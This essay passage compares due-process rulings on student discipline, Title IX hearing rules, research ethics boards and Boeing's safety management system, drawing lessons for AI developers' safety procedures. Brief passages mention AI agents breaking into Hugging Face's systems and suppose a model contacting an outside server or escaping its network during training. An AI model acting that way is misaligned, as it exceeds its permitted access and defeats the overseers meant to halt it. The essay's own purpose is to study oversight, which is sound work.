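State schools and universities are part of government, so they must satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process, which is generally stricter than fair procedure. The US Supreme Court first set out what due process requires for school suspensions in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975). Ohio law allowed public school principals to suspend pupils for up to ten days without a hearing. After disturbances in Columbus in 1971, schools suspended many pupils, including Dwight Lopez, who said he had only been present when others damaged a lunchroom.

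By five votes to four, the justices held that the school must tell a pupil what he has allegedly done and, if he denies it, explain the evidence and listen to his side. A conversation a few minutes after the incident can be enough. In a case of this kind, the pupil has no right to a lawyer, to call witnesses or to cross-examine anyone. The rule binds every public school in the country uniformly, but the step it requires takes perhaps ten minutes. The justices wrote that even shortened trial-type procedures might overwhelm schools and lose more than they saved "in educational effectiveness".

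Three years later, in *Board of Curators v. Horowitz* (1978), the court refused to require a hearing when a university dismisses a student on academic grounds. Charlotte Horowitz was a medical student at the University of Missouri–Kansas City. Her teachers repeatedly criticised her clinical work, attendance and personal hygiene, and the school put her on probation. It then arranged for seven practising physicians to assess her. Two recommended that she graduate on time, two that she leave immediately and three that she continue on probation. After further poor reports, the school dismissed her.

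The justices assumed, without deciding, that the constitution protected her place, but held that she had received enough process because the school had warned her clearly and decided carefully. Justice William Rehnquist gave two main reasons in his opinion for treating academic dismissals differently from disciplinary ones. First, a hearing helps to establish facts, such as what happened in a lunchroom, but deciding whether someone will make a competent doctor takes expert judgement of a long record. Second, formal hearings would turn teachers and students into adversaries and damage the relationship on which teaching depends. This is close to Fuller's argument, though the court applied it only to academic dismissals.

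Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that Horowitz had received enough process but rejected the distinction between academic and disciplinary dismissals. He pointed out that complaints about lateness and hygiene concern conduct, and that a teacher can get the facts about them wrong. He had a point, because if the label determines how much process a student gets, a university can avoid a hearing by describing misconduct as poor academic performance.

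The underlying distinction is still useful if it is applied to individual questions rather than whole cases. Whether a model contacted an outside server is a question of fact that logs and witnesses can settle, and a fixed procedure for gathering that evidence may help. Whether the model is safe enough to release is more a matter of judgment, like whether a student will make a good doctor.

### Boermeester and the right to question an accuser

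Private universities are not part of the state, so neither *Goss* nor *Horowitz* binds them. *Boermeester v. Carry* settled what California's fair procedure doctrine requires of them. The University of Southern California (USC) expelled Matthew Boermeester in 2017 after finding that he had hurt a former girlfriend, whom the court calls Jane Roe, outside her apartment. Roe told a USC investigator that he had grabbed her by the neck and pushed her head against a wall. Two neighbours supported her account. Boermeester admitted putting his hand on her neck but said he was playing around. Roe later withdrew her accusation and said the investigators had manipulated her.

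The investigator interviewed Boermeester, Roe and sixteen other people. Boermeester could read the evidence with his lawyer, attend a hearing of his own and submit questions for an official to put to Roe at hers. He chose to reply in writing rather than attend his hearing, and he submitted no questions. A panel recommended expulsion, an appeal panel recommended a two-year suspension, and a vice president, who made the final decision, expelled him. He could not watch Roe or the other witnesses answer questions in real time.

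An appeals court held by two votes to one that it was unfair for USC to expel Boermeester without letting him cross-examine witnesses at a live hearing, because the case depended on whom to believe. The California Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in July 2023. Justice Groban's opinion extended the fair procedure doctrine to private universities, even though USC has no monopoly over degrees. He reasoned that a university provides a quasi-public service and that a student expelled for violence may not find a place elsewhere. USC therefore owed Boermeester notice and a meaningful opportunity to respond, but he had no right to cross-examine anyone at a live hearing, in person or by video, directly or through an official.

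Three of the reasons concern how universities differ from courts. A university can't compel witnesses to attend, so it depends on people who may refuse to testify in front of the accused student. Its staff may not be trained to rule on objections as questions arise. Running trials would also take money and attention away from education. The court gave considerable weight to this last reason, which resembles the second test for any procedure, its effect on the institution's own purpose.

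The ruling left most of the design to the universities. A university that questions witnesses privately must give the accused student a fair account of their answers, but it may choose between transcripts, recordings and detailed summaries. Groban declined to decide whether a university could refuse a hearing, or whether it must let the accused submit questions when the case depends on an accuser's credibility. The court also sent back to the lower court Boermeester's complaint that one USC official had both investigated him and judged the facts. Combining those roles may affect the accuracy of a decision more than the seating arrangements at a hearing do.

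California Women's Law Center's *California Supreme Court Rules in Boermeester v. Carry* (2023) welcomed the ruling as protection for victims. Nossaman's *Peer Review Hearings Are Not Court Trials* (2023) concluded from it that panels that discipline doctors may also devise their own ways of giving notice and a chance to respond. Wahl (2023), in *Boermeester v. Carry and Title IX*, objected that witnesses who never face cross-examination may exaggerate or lie to support one side. That objection is serious where two people give conflicting accounts and there is no other evidence, but less so in Boermeester's case, since the university also had a video and his admission.

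Other courts have put more weight on cross-examination. Alston & Bird (2023) quote Connecticut's Supreme Court describing it as "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". In *Khan v. Yale University*, decided a month before *Boermeester*, a former student sued his accuser for defamation. The same court refused her the complete immunity that a witness in court would have, because Yale's hearing had lacked safeguards such as sworn testimony and cross-examination. An informal procedure that protects an accuser from cross-examination may therefore expose her to a defamation suit.

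Even the constitutional rule for public universities varies by region. In *Doe v. Baum* (2018), the federal appeals court that covers Michigan held that a public university must allow live cross-examination when it has to choose between competing stories. A year later, in *Haidak v. University of Massachusetts*, the court that covers Massachusetts held that a panel could do the questioning itself if it did so properly.

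### The federal hearing rules

California's legislature had meanwhile passed Senate Bill 493 in 2020, which specifies how most universities that take state money must handle reports of sexual violence and overrides conflicting case law. The law lets each university decide whether it needs a hearing, after considering whether the two sides took part in the investigation and could suggest questions. The court's restraint was therefore partly deference to legislators, and an argument that judges should not design procedures doesn't show that others shouldn't.

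The federal government went much further. Title IX, a 1972 law, forbids sex discrimination in education programmes that receive federal money, and nearly every American university receives some. The US Department of Education has used the law to tell universities how to investigate sexual misconduct, and has changed its instructions several times.

| Period | Source of the federal position | Live hearings at universities |
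|---|---|---|
| 2011–2017 | "Dear Colleague" letter, a guidance document | Not compulsory; the department discouraged students from questioning each other directly |
| 2017–2020 | Interim guidance | Each university's choice |
| From August 2020 | Formal regulation | Compulsory, with cross-examination by advisers |
| August 2024 – January 2025 | Replacement regulation, which courts blocked in about half the states | Each university's choice, unless other law required one |
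| Since January 2025 | The 2020 regulation again | Compulsory |

In the 2011 letter, the department asked universities to decide cases on the balance of probabilities so that victims could prove their claims more easily. The letter was guidance, but universities had good reason to treat it as binding because the department could threaten their federal funding. Accused students sued over the procedures that followed, and the department withdrew the letter in 2017.

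The 2020 regulation is a clear example of a rule that requires specific steps. When a formal complaint goes to a hearing, each side's adviser must be allowed to question the other side and the witnesses directly, orally and in real time. The university must provide a free adviser to anyone who lacks one. The official in charge must decide whether each question is relevant before the witness answers, and must explain any decision to exclude a question. The students may sit in separate rooms connected by video.

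One step turned out particularly badly because, if a witness or either student refused cross-examination, the university could not rely on anything that person had said, even to an investigator months earlier. A federal court in Massachusetts struck this clause down in 2021, partly because an accused student could exclude his own admissions by not attending the hearing. If Boermeester and Roe had both refused questioning under such a rule, USC would have had to ignore her first statement and his admission. It would have had little other evidence except the neighbours' testimony, if they came, and a grainy video without sound.

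The regulation also covers only conduct within a university's programmes, which roughly means its premises, its activities and buildings that recognised student groups control. A university can use a different procedure for an assault in a private flat across the road. The uniform rule therefore leaves universities running two systems and gives each side in a case an incentive to argue about which one applies.

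The department's 2024 regulation again let universities choose between live hearings and separate meetings at which an official asks questions for both sides. In January 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky struck down the whole regulation nationwide, including the hearing provisions. He objected mainly that the department had no authority to treat gender identity as part of sex discrimination. The department then told universities to return to the 2020 regulation. Federal law may therefore require California's private universities to hold the live hearings that, under *Boermeester*, state law does not require.

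It is hard to say which version worked better. When the department proposed dropping compulsory hearings in 2022, it said that growing evidence cast doubt on whether cross-examination was the best way to find the truth in student cases, and that separate questioning was more likely to find it. This claim about questioning methods did not establish how many more cases universities would decide correctly, or whether students would be safer. California's attorney general told the court in *Boermeester* that live hearings would deter witnesses. That is plausible, but Roe was frightened enough to ask to withdraw her statement under a system that never required her to face Boermeester.

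Counts of complaints won't settle the matter either. A fall in reports after universities introduce live hearings may mean that assaults have become rarer, or that victims have decided a complaint isn't worth the cross-examination. The 2020 regulation also took effect when the pandemic had emptied many campuses, so a simple comparison with the year before would mislead.

The harm from instability is easier to see. Each time the department changed the federal instructions, usually after a change of president, a university that followed them closely had to redesign its procedure, retrain its staff and explain the new rules to students. This doesn't show that a detailed procedure must be a bad one, and the minimum from *Goss* has lasted for half a century. But *Goss* requires a short conversation that hardly anyone opposes. Compulsory cross-examination favours one side in a political dispute,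 so each new administration had a reason to replace its predecessor's version.

### Protecting members and protecting outsiders

Fair procedure protects people from an institution they belong to or want to join. *Goss* does the same, as do most of the Title IX rules, since under them the accuser and the accused are usually both students or staff. AI safety procedures, by contrast, mainly protect outsiders. For example, Hugging Face was an outsider when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and a right to a hearing inside OpenAI would not have helped it.

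This weakens Chafee's case for restraint toward AI developers. He could assume that a dissatisfied member could often leave, but people outside a company can't escape its mistakes by resigning. Self-government is also easier to defend when those who govern suffer most of the harm from governing badly. Chafee's doubts about an outsider's competence still apply, and so does Fuller's warning, because a procedure that people inside a company follow without thinking may fail to protect the public just as it may fail to protect a member. The ethics review of research at universities is a closer parallel, since it exists for the people whom researchers study.

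A hearing protects a student because the university must listen before it acts, but the same delay could also be dangerous at an AI developer. If a head of research had a right to be heard before anyone could halt a training run, a model that had escaped its network would keep running while the hearing was arranged. Under *Goss*, a school may remove a dangerous pupil at once and hold the hearing as soon as practicable. Under a sensible stop rule, the developer would routinely halt the run first and hear objections afterwards.

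Employees who raise the alarm are like members of an association who face expulsion, because they can lose their livelihood. Giving them notice and a chance to answer before the company dismisses them would protect them as it protects those members. It would also make it harder for a company to dismiss the only person who had told the board about a leak.

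## Research ethics boards in universities

Since 1974, American institutions seeking federal health money for research on people have had to set up a committee called an institutional review board. A medical school professor, for example, needs the board's permission before testing a drug on a volunteer. No other internal safety review imposed from outside has run for so long at so many research institutions.

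Congress acted after a scandal over a study at Tuskegee, Alabama. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following hundreds of African American men there, some of them with syphilis, to record how the disease developed. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recounts that penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the men with syphilis were not offered it until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. In 1966 Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist, had already described 22 studies he considered unethical, including one in which doctors injected live cancer cells into hospital patients. Respectable researchers had published such work without embarrassment, which made it hard to argue that professional conscience was enough.

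In 1991 the Department of Health and Human Services and other federal agencies adopted the Common Rule, a shared regulation for these boards. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for research on the drugs and devices it regulates.

### What the Common Rule fixes

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires a board to have at least five members with varying backgrounds, including a scientist, a non-scientist, and someone with no other connection to the institution. Members may not review a study in which they have a conflicting interest. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) sets the quorum at a majority of members, including a non-scientist, and a study needs approval from a majority of those present. The later revision kept these requirements.

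Expedited review is a faster route in which the chair or an experienced member decides alone. It is for minor changes to approved studies and for certain kinds of research with no more than minimal risk. Under the FDA's version of the rule in the e-CFR, these reviewers can approve a study, but only the full board can reject one.

To approve a study, a board must find that its design minimizes the risks to participants, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the importance of the knowledge. It must also check how the researchers will choose participants, obtain their informed consent and protect their privacy. Under the original Common Rule, the board had to review each continuing study at least once a year. A board can also suspend a study that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm.

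A dean may stop a study that the ethics board has approved, but nobody in the institution may authorise one that it has rejected. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no comparable power, since the company's leaders may decide without it.

These steps are required, but institutions keep a good deal of freedom. They decide how many boards to have, whom to appoint, how many staff to hire and whether to add their own rules. They can also use an independent board, usually a commercial one, instead of their own. More importantly, the Common Rule doesn't define how much risk is reasonable, so two boards can follow every step and reach opposite conclusions about the same study.

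### One study at 43 clinics

Lee Green and three colleagues sought approval to run an observational study at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. In a 2006 article in *Health Services Research*, they reported that they had designed the study to qualify for expedited review. Ten sites gave it expedited review, 31 required full review, one exempted it from review, and one rejected it as too risky.

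Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. The research team spent about 4,680 staff hours on the applications over 19 months. About three quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly over the wording of the consent form, and only 12% asked for any change to the procedures or substance of the study. Twelve sites requested changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted.

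The study covers a single health system, and its authors were describing a process that had frustrated them. But they sent every site the same protocol (the written plan of a study), so differences in the proposals can't explain why the sites decided differently. The expense might have been justified if the extra scrutiny had made participants safer, but at some sites it made them less safe.

Boards can also be too lenient. In 2009 GAO reported an undercover test in which it contacted three independent boards about a fictitious medical device. One board, which later ceased operations, approved the protocol. Three boards are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but the test shows that a board can review and approve a protocol without noticing that the product doesn't exist.

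### The death of Ellen Roche

Ellen Roche was a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician at Johns Hopkins University. In May 2001 she volunteered for an asthma study there and inhaled hexamethonium, a chemical that doctors had once used to treat high blood pressure. The study was meant to show how healthy lungs keep their airways open. She developed a cough, entered intensive care five days after inhaling the chemical and died on 2 June, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2002).

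The board at the university's Bayview Medical Center had approved the study. Inspectors from the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the Common Rule for federally funded health research, arrived in July. In its letter of 19 July, OHRP (2001) found that neither the researchers nor the board had obtained published work linking hexamethonium to lung damage, though an ordinary database search would have identified it. The supplier had labelled the chemical for laboratory use only, not as a drug, but the board didn't know this. The consent form called it a "medication" and didn't mention possible lung damage.

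Some reviewers seem to have noticed that information was missing. Global Key Solutions' *FDA 483*, a commercial summary of the FDA's inspection findings, reports that members wrote questions about the dose and about animal studies, and that nobody passed these questions on to the investigator. The lead researcher also relied on a misleading 1978 study. California Healthline's *UCSF 1978 Study Didn’t Report Outcomes in Research Similar to Johns Hopkins* reports that he described it as the main evidence that people could safely inhale large doses. The study had not reported that two of its volunteers became ill, one seriously.

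The best chance to save Roche probably came after the board approved the study. She was the third person to inhale the chemical. The first had coughed and been short of breath for eight days, and the researchers gave the chemical to others before those symptoms had gone and before telling the board. The Common Rule already required them to report unexpected problems promptly. A stricter rule, barring further doses until someone outside the team had looked at the first volunteer, might have protected Roche even after a poor initial review.

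The FDA could also have examined the chemical before anyone inhaled it. David Lepay, a senior adviser there, told Bren (2001) that the researchers should have consulted the agency, which would have reviewed the toxicity data and required a warning that the drug was unapproved.

### What the inspectors added

A team from the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) spent three days at Johns Hopkins. It read the files of more than 60 protocols, interviewed board members and listened to recordings of two meetings. Most new protocols that required a full board meeting were never discussed at one, because a subcommittee dealt with them beforehand. The medical school's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings. OHRP also thought that two boards were too few for the school's volume of research.

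OHRP suspended all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins's medical school, its hospital and several related institutions. The order affected about 2,400 studies and at least 15,000 patients and volunteers, according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*. Existing participants could continue if stopping would have been bad for them. Three days later, in a second letter, OHRP (2001) allowed studies to resume if they had qualified for expedited review or if a full board meeting had properly approved them in the past year. The others had to wait for a proper review.

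Hopkins disputed the findings about its meetings and argued that its subcommittee identified the important issues in advance. OHRP did not object to using a subcommittee, but found that this one had replaced review by the full board. It added that the university had not disclosed the practice in its written policies or in a report it sent in December 2000. OHRP had written to Hopkins in October 2000 that yearly reviews must be "substantive and meaningful". The letter evidently had little effect, and neither did the example of medical schools in Oklahoma, Alabama, North Carolina and Massachusetts, where, as Sibbald notes, safety concerns had halted trials since 1998.

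*Hopkins Medicine moving past 'most taxing of years'* (Bor, 2002) reported that the boards still had a backlog nine months after the suspension. The medical school's dean, Edward Miller, had called the measure "draconian" and said that nobody appreciated what it would do to the patients in the studies. He had a point, because a promising trial can lose months while its board deals with problems elsewhere. But the suspension forced Hopkins to produce a reform plan within two days, which months of correspondence had failed to do.

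In August 2002 OHRP lifted its remaining restrictions (OHRP 2002). It praised new training, additional staff, better procedures and an increase in the medical school's boards from two to four. These were changes to the review system, and they don't show that fewer volunteers came to harm. More boards probably helped, since members with fewer protocols have more time to read each one. OHRP's director, Greg Koski, told department chairmen at Hopkins that they needed "a culture of conscience rather than a culture of compliance", although his agency could enforce only compliance. His concern is close to Fuller's worry about creeping legalism.

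### Counting minutes

In 2023, GAO examined how well federal agencies supervise the country's roughly 2,300 boards. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, the FDA completed an average of 133 inspections a year. OHRP completed about seven a year, covering less than 1% of the boards it oversees, and had only three or four people in its compliance division. OHRP can also be slow to close cases. Its *Determination Letter* (2022) closed an evaluation of New York University's medical school opened in May 2014.

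The FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 4% of its inspections. The most common problems it cited in formal letters to boards were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. OHRP, whose inspections are more thorough, found violations in the conduct of boards in 42% of cases. The agencies don't choose boards at random, and many of OHRP's inspections follow complaints, so these percentages don't show how many boards are bad. OHRP imposed no restrictions on any board or institution for violations it found in those twelve years, so the Hopkins suspension seems to belong to a period of stricter enforcement.

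Even basic information was unreliable. Inspectors choose boards partly by how many protocols each handles, but one organisation with eight boards reported their combined total for each one.

Neither agency had tried to establish whether boards protect research participants. GAO found no validated measure for doing so, although federal bodies and others had been calling for one since the late 1990s. Such a measure would be hard to design because participants may be seriously injured despite a careful review or unharmed despite a careless one. Researchers, hospitals and sponsors also affect safety, which makes it difficult to isolate the board's contribution. Of the eleven organisations whose practices GAO examined, nine collected performance data, mostly on things such as the number of reviews, how long they took and customer satisfaction.

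While revising the Common Rule, officials considered creating a central database of harm to participants, which might have allowed comparisons between boards. They dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the figures would be valid. Those doubts were reasonable, but as a result the government revised the rule without knowing what the old version had achieved.

### Critics and defenders

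Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that the ethics board system does more harm than good and can't be repaired. In his view, research seldom injures people seriously, while boards delay and distort studies that could save lives. He also argues that boards make unpredictable decisions because they have vague standards and little accountability. He would rely much more on the ordinary law and professional discipline that govern doctors outside research.

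The 43-clinic study is good evidence for this argument's claim about unpredictability, and a case from Michigan supports its claim about lives. Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins and his colleagues persuaded intensive care units there to use a short checklist when inserting catheters, and reported in 2006 that bloodstream infections had fallen by as much as two thirds. OHRP then decided that the Hopkins board had wrongly exempted the project from review, and work stopped until the office concluded in 2008 that it could continue. Doctors could have used the same checklist without permission if they didn't study the results. The infection figures came from a comparison over time without a control group, so they may overstate the benefit, but it's hard to see how the interruption protected anyone.

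Philip Hamburger, a constitutional scholar at Columbia, has a different objection. In *The New Censorship* (2004), he compares the boards to the licensing system of seventeenth-century England, which required printers to get official permission before publishing. The US constitution's protection of free speech was meant to rule out such systems. But under the Common Rule, a scholar may need permission before asking an adult some questions and writing down the answers. Hamburger argues that the government can't get around this protection by making universities do the licensing as a condition of their funding. On this view, prior review damages academic freedom even if the board approves every study promptly, because scholars avoid questions that a board might dislike.

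Defenders can answer that giving someone hexamethonium is an act, and that the state may require permission for dangerous acts even when a scholar performs them. Hamburger's objection is therefore much stronger for interviews than for drug trials. The American Association of University Professors took roughly this position in 2006, when it recommended that researchers who only survey or interview adults, or watch them in public places, should not need a board's approval.

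Tuskegee and the Roche case are the defenders' best evidence on safety. At Tuskegee, government doctors left men untreated for decades, and no committee independent of the study had the power to make them stop. In the Roche case, the Hopkins board reviewed the study poorly before a death that a quick search might have prevented. Compensation can't help a person who has died, and volunteers can't easily judge how toxic a chemical is. Defenders can also explain why serious injuries are rare without conceding Schneider's point, since researchers may design safer studies because they know a board will read them.

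Both sides are guessing about what would have happened otherwise, because nobody counts the injuries that boards prevent or the studies that researchers abandon before applying. Still, the critics have shown that review of low-risk work is often wasteful, while the defenders' cases all concern research that could seriously harm people. That is a reason to match the amount of review to the risk, as the government has more or less tried to do.

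### The revised rule

The revision, published in 2017, freed many low-risk studies from yearly review after initial approval, exempted more kinds of study from board review altogether, and excluded journalism and oral history from its definition of research. These changes addressed some of Hamburger's examples, but much other research still needed a board's permission.

Since January 2020, federally funded studies at several American institutions have generally needed the approval of a single board. The researchers at the 43 clinics would have needed one decision instead of 43. But if that board misses something, no second board is likely to catch it. A university may also have to rely on an outside board whose quality it can't assess. The share of research on certain investigational drugs reviewed by independent boards rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, while mergers reduced the number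 of such boards. Some policymakers worry that a board paid for each review has a reason to please its customers.

The FDA later found that these boards handled about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection in 2023 and 2024. It now plans to visit each one at least once every five years. GAO's tracking page, whose latest entries date from June 2024, lists all four of the study's recommendations as open or only partly addressed, including the one on measuring effectiveness.

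From May 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, stopped treating basic experiments on people as clinical trials. The aim was to reduce administrative burden, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH updates 'clinical trial' definition* (2026). Basic experiments must still follow the other rules for clinical research, but they can be dangerous. Roche's study, which investigated how healthy lungs work, would probably count as one.

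In November, NIH proposed safety-monitoring plans for all the clinical research it supports, with independent monitoring depending on the risk (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *NIH proposes one safety-monitoring standard for all its clinical research*). These plans might protect someone in Roche's position better than another initial review would, provided that a bad reaction in one volunteer stops the next dose.

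Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes a new US requirement for internal review of dangerous biological research. Institutions with federal life sciences funding must now assess all their life sciences research for the risks the policy covers, set up a review structure and name a responsible official. An institution that violates the policy can lose its eligibility for funding for up to five years. Because institutions must assess everything, reviewers could end up spending most of their time on harmless projects, which is the problem that the Common Rule's revision tried to solve.

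### Testing a board

Regulators have no measure of how well ethics boards protect people, so they have changed the required procedures in response to whichever complaint was loudest. After a death, they asked Hopkins for more boards, more training and better records. After complaints about delay, they removed yearly reviews. Both changes may have been sensible, but nobody can say how much protection the first added or the second removed. Inspectors can check whether minutes exist much more easily than whether the board considered the right danger.

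GAO suggests three partial measures of board performance: sending boards mock protocols to see whether they identify the main ethical problems, having other experts audit their meetings, and asking study participants whether they felt protected. Mock protocols seem the most promising, because the tester knows what a good reviewer should find. Sending the same one to fifty boards would show how often they miss a danger and how much they disagree. It would not show how researchers behave after approval, which is where the Hopkins study went most badly wrong.

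An AI developer's procedure would be easier to test this way. A regulator could have a false but realistic record placed in a training log, showing a model contacting an outside server, and time how long it took to reach someone with authority to halt the run. A law requiring such drills would give inspectors better evidence than a safety committee's minutes.

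## Boeing's mandatory safety management system

Aviation regulators ask companies for a safety management system, a company-wide routine for finding hazards, deciding which ones matter and checking that the remedies work. This is broader than an ethics board's review, which covers one proposed study at a time. Boeing promised the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2015 to set one up. In January 2024, a door-sized piece of fuselage blew off a nearly new Boeing 737 in flight because four bolts were missing when the aircraft left the factory.

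A safety management system has four parts, which the industry calls pillars:

- Safety policy sets the company's goals and says who answers for them. Federal rules require a named accountable executive, who has final authority over operations and controls the money and staff they need.
- Safety risk management covers identifying hazards, judging how likely and how serious they are, and choosing remedies.
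- Safety assurance means checking afterwards whether the remedies worked.
- Safety promotion is the training and communication that lets everyone else take part.

FAA (2024) describes the system's aim as finding hazards early through a structured, repeatable process, with remedies suited to each organisation's operations. This is management-based regulation, so every company must have a system and go through the same broad stages. But an aircraft maker and an air tour operator can design very different systems.

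### One hazard at Renton

Workers at Boeing's 737 assembly plant in Renton, Washington, sometimes have to reopen or remove something the company has already inspected and accepted. Boeing's instructions then require a removal record, which lists what came off and which inspections must follow. If nobody creates the record, inspectors don't know there is anything to inspect.

Suppose a mechanic notices colleagues removing parts without a record and reports it through Speak Up, Boeing's confidential reporting portal. Safety staff first decide whether to do a risk assessment, which they should if an existing control is failing. The assessors look for causes, such as a confusing instruction, and for consequences, such as an aircraft leaving the factory with a part missing. They choose a remedy and a target level of risk. Someone then monitors whether unrecorded removals become rarer, and the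 company tells the workforce, including the mechanic, what it has changed. If the remedy would slow the production line, the accountable executive has the authority to accept the delay.

The hazard was real, and Boeing took years to deal with it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), gives the history. Between January 2019 and April 2024, employees filed 35 Speak Up reports about the removal instruction, and Boeing was still investigating ten of them at the end of that period. Between 2013 and 2023, Boeing made eleven substantive revisions to the instruction, which grew to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases in which the rule applied. One executive told investigators that whenever people failed to follow it, the company tried to clarify it or add information.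 Boeing also sent twelve alerts about removals in four years, typically by company email.

In June 2023 Boeing finally opened a formal risk assessment of removals, which was still unfinished in January 2024. A revised instruction followed in June 2024. Boeing also added training and changed its software so that only people who had completed the training could start a removal record. The software change could backfire if an untrained worker in a hurry removes the part without a record.

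### From a settlement to a regulation

When the FAA asked manufacturers about safety management systems in 2009, Boeing replied that it liked the principles but expected the benefits to its own safety and compliance "to be small". It wanted companies to adopt such systems voluntarily and worried mainly that a regulation might disrupt safety processes that already worked. Opponents of uniform procedures for AI developers make much the same argument.

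Six years later, Boeing gave up some of that freedom to settle 13 FAA investigations into alleged lapses in quality and certification. It paid $12 million and pledged to carry out a safety management plan that met international standards. The settlement text (FAA, 2015) refers to improving Boeing's "self-correcting systems" so that they would prevent violations "without the need for FAA involvement".

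Two new 737 MAX aircraft then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's board set up a permanent safety committee, and the company launched Speak Up and began extending its safety management system to all its businesses. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act required the FAA to start writing a rule that would make safety management systems mandatory for companies that both design and build aircraft, and to convene outside experts to review how Boeing managed safety.

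That same month the FAA accepted Boeing's system as meeting the intent of its existing standards. It also agreed terms for further penalties, because Boeing had not met all its obligations under the 2015 settlement. The penalties, announced in February 2021, included $5.4 million that the FAA had deferred under the settlement. The two decisions are compatible, since the settlement covered more than the safety management system, but they show that outsiders can learn little about a company's conduct from formal acceptance of its system.

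Boeing's system became operational in June 2021, after the settlement's five-year term had ended and before the regulation existed. For its first three years, the FAA classed the system as voluntary, although Boeing had promised it under threat of penalties. The FAA issued the final rule, *Safety Management Systems* (2024), in April 2024. According to the FAA's *SMS for Design and Manufacturing Organizations*, the rule took effect on 28 May and responded to an order from Congress and recommendations from the NTSB and two advisory committees. Boeing has 36 months to comply.

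Labelling the system voluntary affected how the FAA oversaw it. An FAA manager told the NTSB that the agency had no guidance for overseeing a voluntary programme. None of the inspectors the NTSB interviewed had audited Boeing's system, and most had not yet attended training on such systems. An agreement can bind a company years before a statute does, as this one did, but unless checking it becomes part of routine inspections, it may expire just as the company starts doing what it promised.

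### What 250 interviews found

The expert panel that Congress had asked for met for the first time in March 2023 and included specialists from NASA and the FAA. Congress wanted to know whether Boeing's safety management encouraged a good safety culture, whether the company had instilled a commitment to safety above all else, and whether it could be trusted with the certification work that the FAA delegates to it. Over 1,000 Boeing employees, known as unit members, approve designs and witness tests on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries.

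The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, draws on more than 4,000 pages of company documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews, and contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Boeing's documented procedures followed the international framework and the FAA's, but many employees could not explain the system's purpose or procedures. The panel thought the documents were written more to satisfy regulators than to tell an ordinary employee what to do. Boeing revised its main manual between 2022 and 2023 and described the changes only as "Major Rewrite".

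People in every kind of job doubted that the system would last. To avoid disrupting its older safety processes, a danger it had warned about in 2009, Boeing ran the new system beside them, and employees couldn't tell how the two fitted together. The company counted how many people had finished the training, much as ethics boards count reviews, but did not measure whether they had learned anything.

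The panel found opportunities for retaliation and fear of it more than proven cases. Managers who set pay or handled discipline might also have to investigate safety reports from their own part of the company, which made some employees hesitate to report. Employees distrusted the anonymity of Speak Up, were unsure which of several channels to use and preferred to tell their manager. Telling a manager may have worked well in many cases, but the panel couldn't verify that anyone recorded those conversations or followed them up. Boeing had reorganised the unit members' management to protect them from pressure. The panel agreed that this helped, but a unit member who delivered bad news could still suffer when the company ranked people for pay or furlough. Some engineers in the unit had little contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones.

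The panel also praised the training for becoming more practical each year, and said a scheme in which trained employees taught the principles to their own work groups was going well.

The panel's methods were mostly qualitative, and its report refers to "many" or "some" employees without giving numbers. Confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's documents out of the published report, and some interviewees said the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel didn't compare Boeing with its own record before 2021 or with another manufacturer, so it can't establish whether the system made anyone safer or less safe, but it does show that a regulator can accept a system that much of the workforce doesn't understand.

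### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, Alaska Airlines flight 1282 lost the plug that fills an unused exit while climbing away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people on board had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's Renton factory had opened the plug the previous September so that others could repair rivets nearby. Someone later closed it without its four securing bolts, when none of the specialists allowed to work on doors was on duty. Because nobody had created a removal record, no inspector checked the plug.

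The NTSB named Boeing's failure to give factory workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the removal process as the probable cause of the plug blowing off. It named the FAA's ineffective inspections and audit planning as a contributing factor. The safety management system does not appear in the probable cause statement. Separately, the NTSB called the system "an immature program" that lacked formal FAA oversight and had not proactively identified the risk. Boeing had two relevant risk assessments under way, one on removals and one on training, but had no remedies from either in place in time. The investigators don't claim that a finished assessment would have kept the bolts from being left out, and there is reason to doubt it after eleven revisions of the same instruction.

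The NTSB's investigators were equally cautious about whether workers were afraid to raise concerns. None of the fifteen people from the production line whom they asked could explain what a safety management system was. Most said they were comfortable taking concerns to their managers, though a few worried about reprisals. The NTSB designed a wider survey of the workforce but abandoned it after a seven-week strike, because the answers would no longer describe the factory as it had been in September 2023. It concluded that it could not assess Boeing's safety culture. The expert panel's findings can't replace that assessment, because Congress had not asked the panel to investigate accidents and it concentrated on the certification work delegated to Boeing.

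### After the accident

The FAA stopped Boeing from expanding 737 production, sent more inspectors to the factory and required a detailed plan for quality and safety. In September 2024, the FAA accepted all 53 of the review panel's recommendations (FAA, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024). Of these, 44 were addressed to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both.

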